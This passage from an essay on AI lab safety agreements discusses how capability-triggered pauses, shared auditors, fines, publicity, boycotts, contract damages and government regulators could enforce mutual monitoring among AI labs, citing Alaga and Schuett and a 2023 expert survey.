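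A pause can be required even when no lab has broken a promise. The lab that finds a dangerous capability has to report it and stop, while competitors without a similar model can carry on and catch up, so a lab may prefer not to test thoroughly. Alaga and Schuett also see a danger that a lab which is behind might try to trigger a pause. A shared auditor reduces both problems by running the same tests on every lab's models, but somebody must still define a failed test and decide which models count as similar, and Alaga and Schuett leave both questions open.

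In a 2023 survey of 51 experts, 93% thought labs should pause after detecting sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The experts were much less enthusiastic about labs scrutinising one another, which scored 0.7 on a scale from −2 to 2. Lab employees gave it 1.2 and academics 0.3, although the difference was not statistically significant. Resistance to rival monitoring did not seem to come mainly from the labs' own staff at the time.

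### Who would impose a penalty

A fine can sustain an agreement when the threat of a return to racing is too weak to do so. At *δ* = 0.4, even perfect monitoring fails in the repeated game. But if the monitor catches a cheat half the time, a fine of about 2.7 is enough to deter cheating, which is a little less than a lab earns in one month of restraint. The fine works only if someone can collect it and the lab still cares about money after winning the race.

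Publicity is the easiest penalty to impose because an evaluator, an employee or a rival can announce a breach without anyone's permission. The lab could then lose customers and recruits. But members of the chemical association, which considered shame its most effective tool, improved no faster than other firms. Publicity probably works better when it leads to a further penalty, as a poor INPO rating can lead to higher insurance premiums.

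If a lab broke the agreement, the others could, within a day and without going to court, cut off its access to their models, stop warning it about incidents, and withdraw their engineers. This might cost the lab tens of millions of dollars, but a lead in AI could be worth billions, and losing the warnings would also make the lab less safe. A cloud company could do far more damage by refusing to rent the lab chips, but it would lose a large customer. If several suppliers or labs agreed to cut the lab off together, the boycott could itself break competition law.

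Contract damages could be larger. The injured labs would claim them before an arbitrator or a court. If cheating were worth $10 billion and had a 50% chance of being discovered, damages alone would have to reach $20 billion to deter it. American courts generally refuse to enforce a contractual sum meant to punish rather than compensate, and the injured labs would struggle to prove what a rival's head start had cost them. Alaga and Schuett add that a court often can't force a company to keep its promise, so a lab might pay and carry on. The labs could make payment more certain by depositing money with a neutral agent beforehand, but few would tie up $20 billion.

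Only a government could both fine a lab and make it stop. Under current law, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives the public about its safety promises, state attorneys general can sue, and securities regulators can punish false statements to investors. These actions take months or years, and a training run might be finished by then. The bills before Congress that would let an agency block a dangerous model would therefore help mutual monitoring more than another voluntary promise, even if the agency rarely used the power.

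Somebody would still have to report the breach to the regulator, and a rival that has broken a promise of its own might keep quiet. The contract could take that choice away from rivals by requiring the auditor to notify the regulator within a day or two whenever a lab fails a check and cannot explain why.
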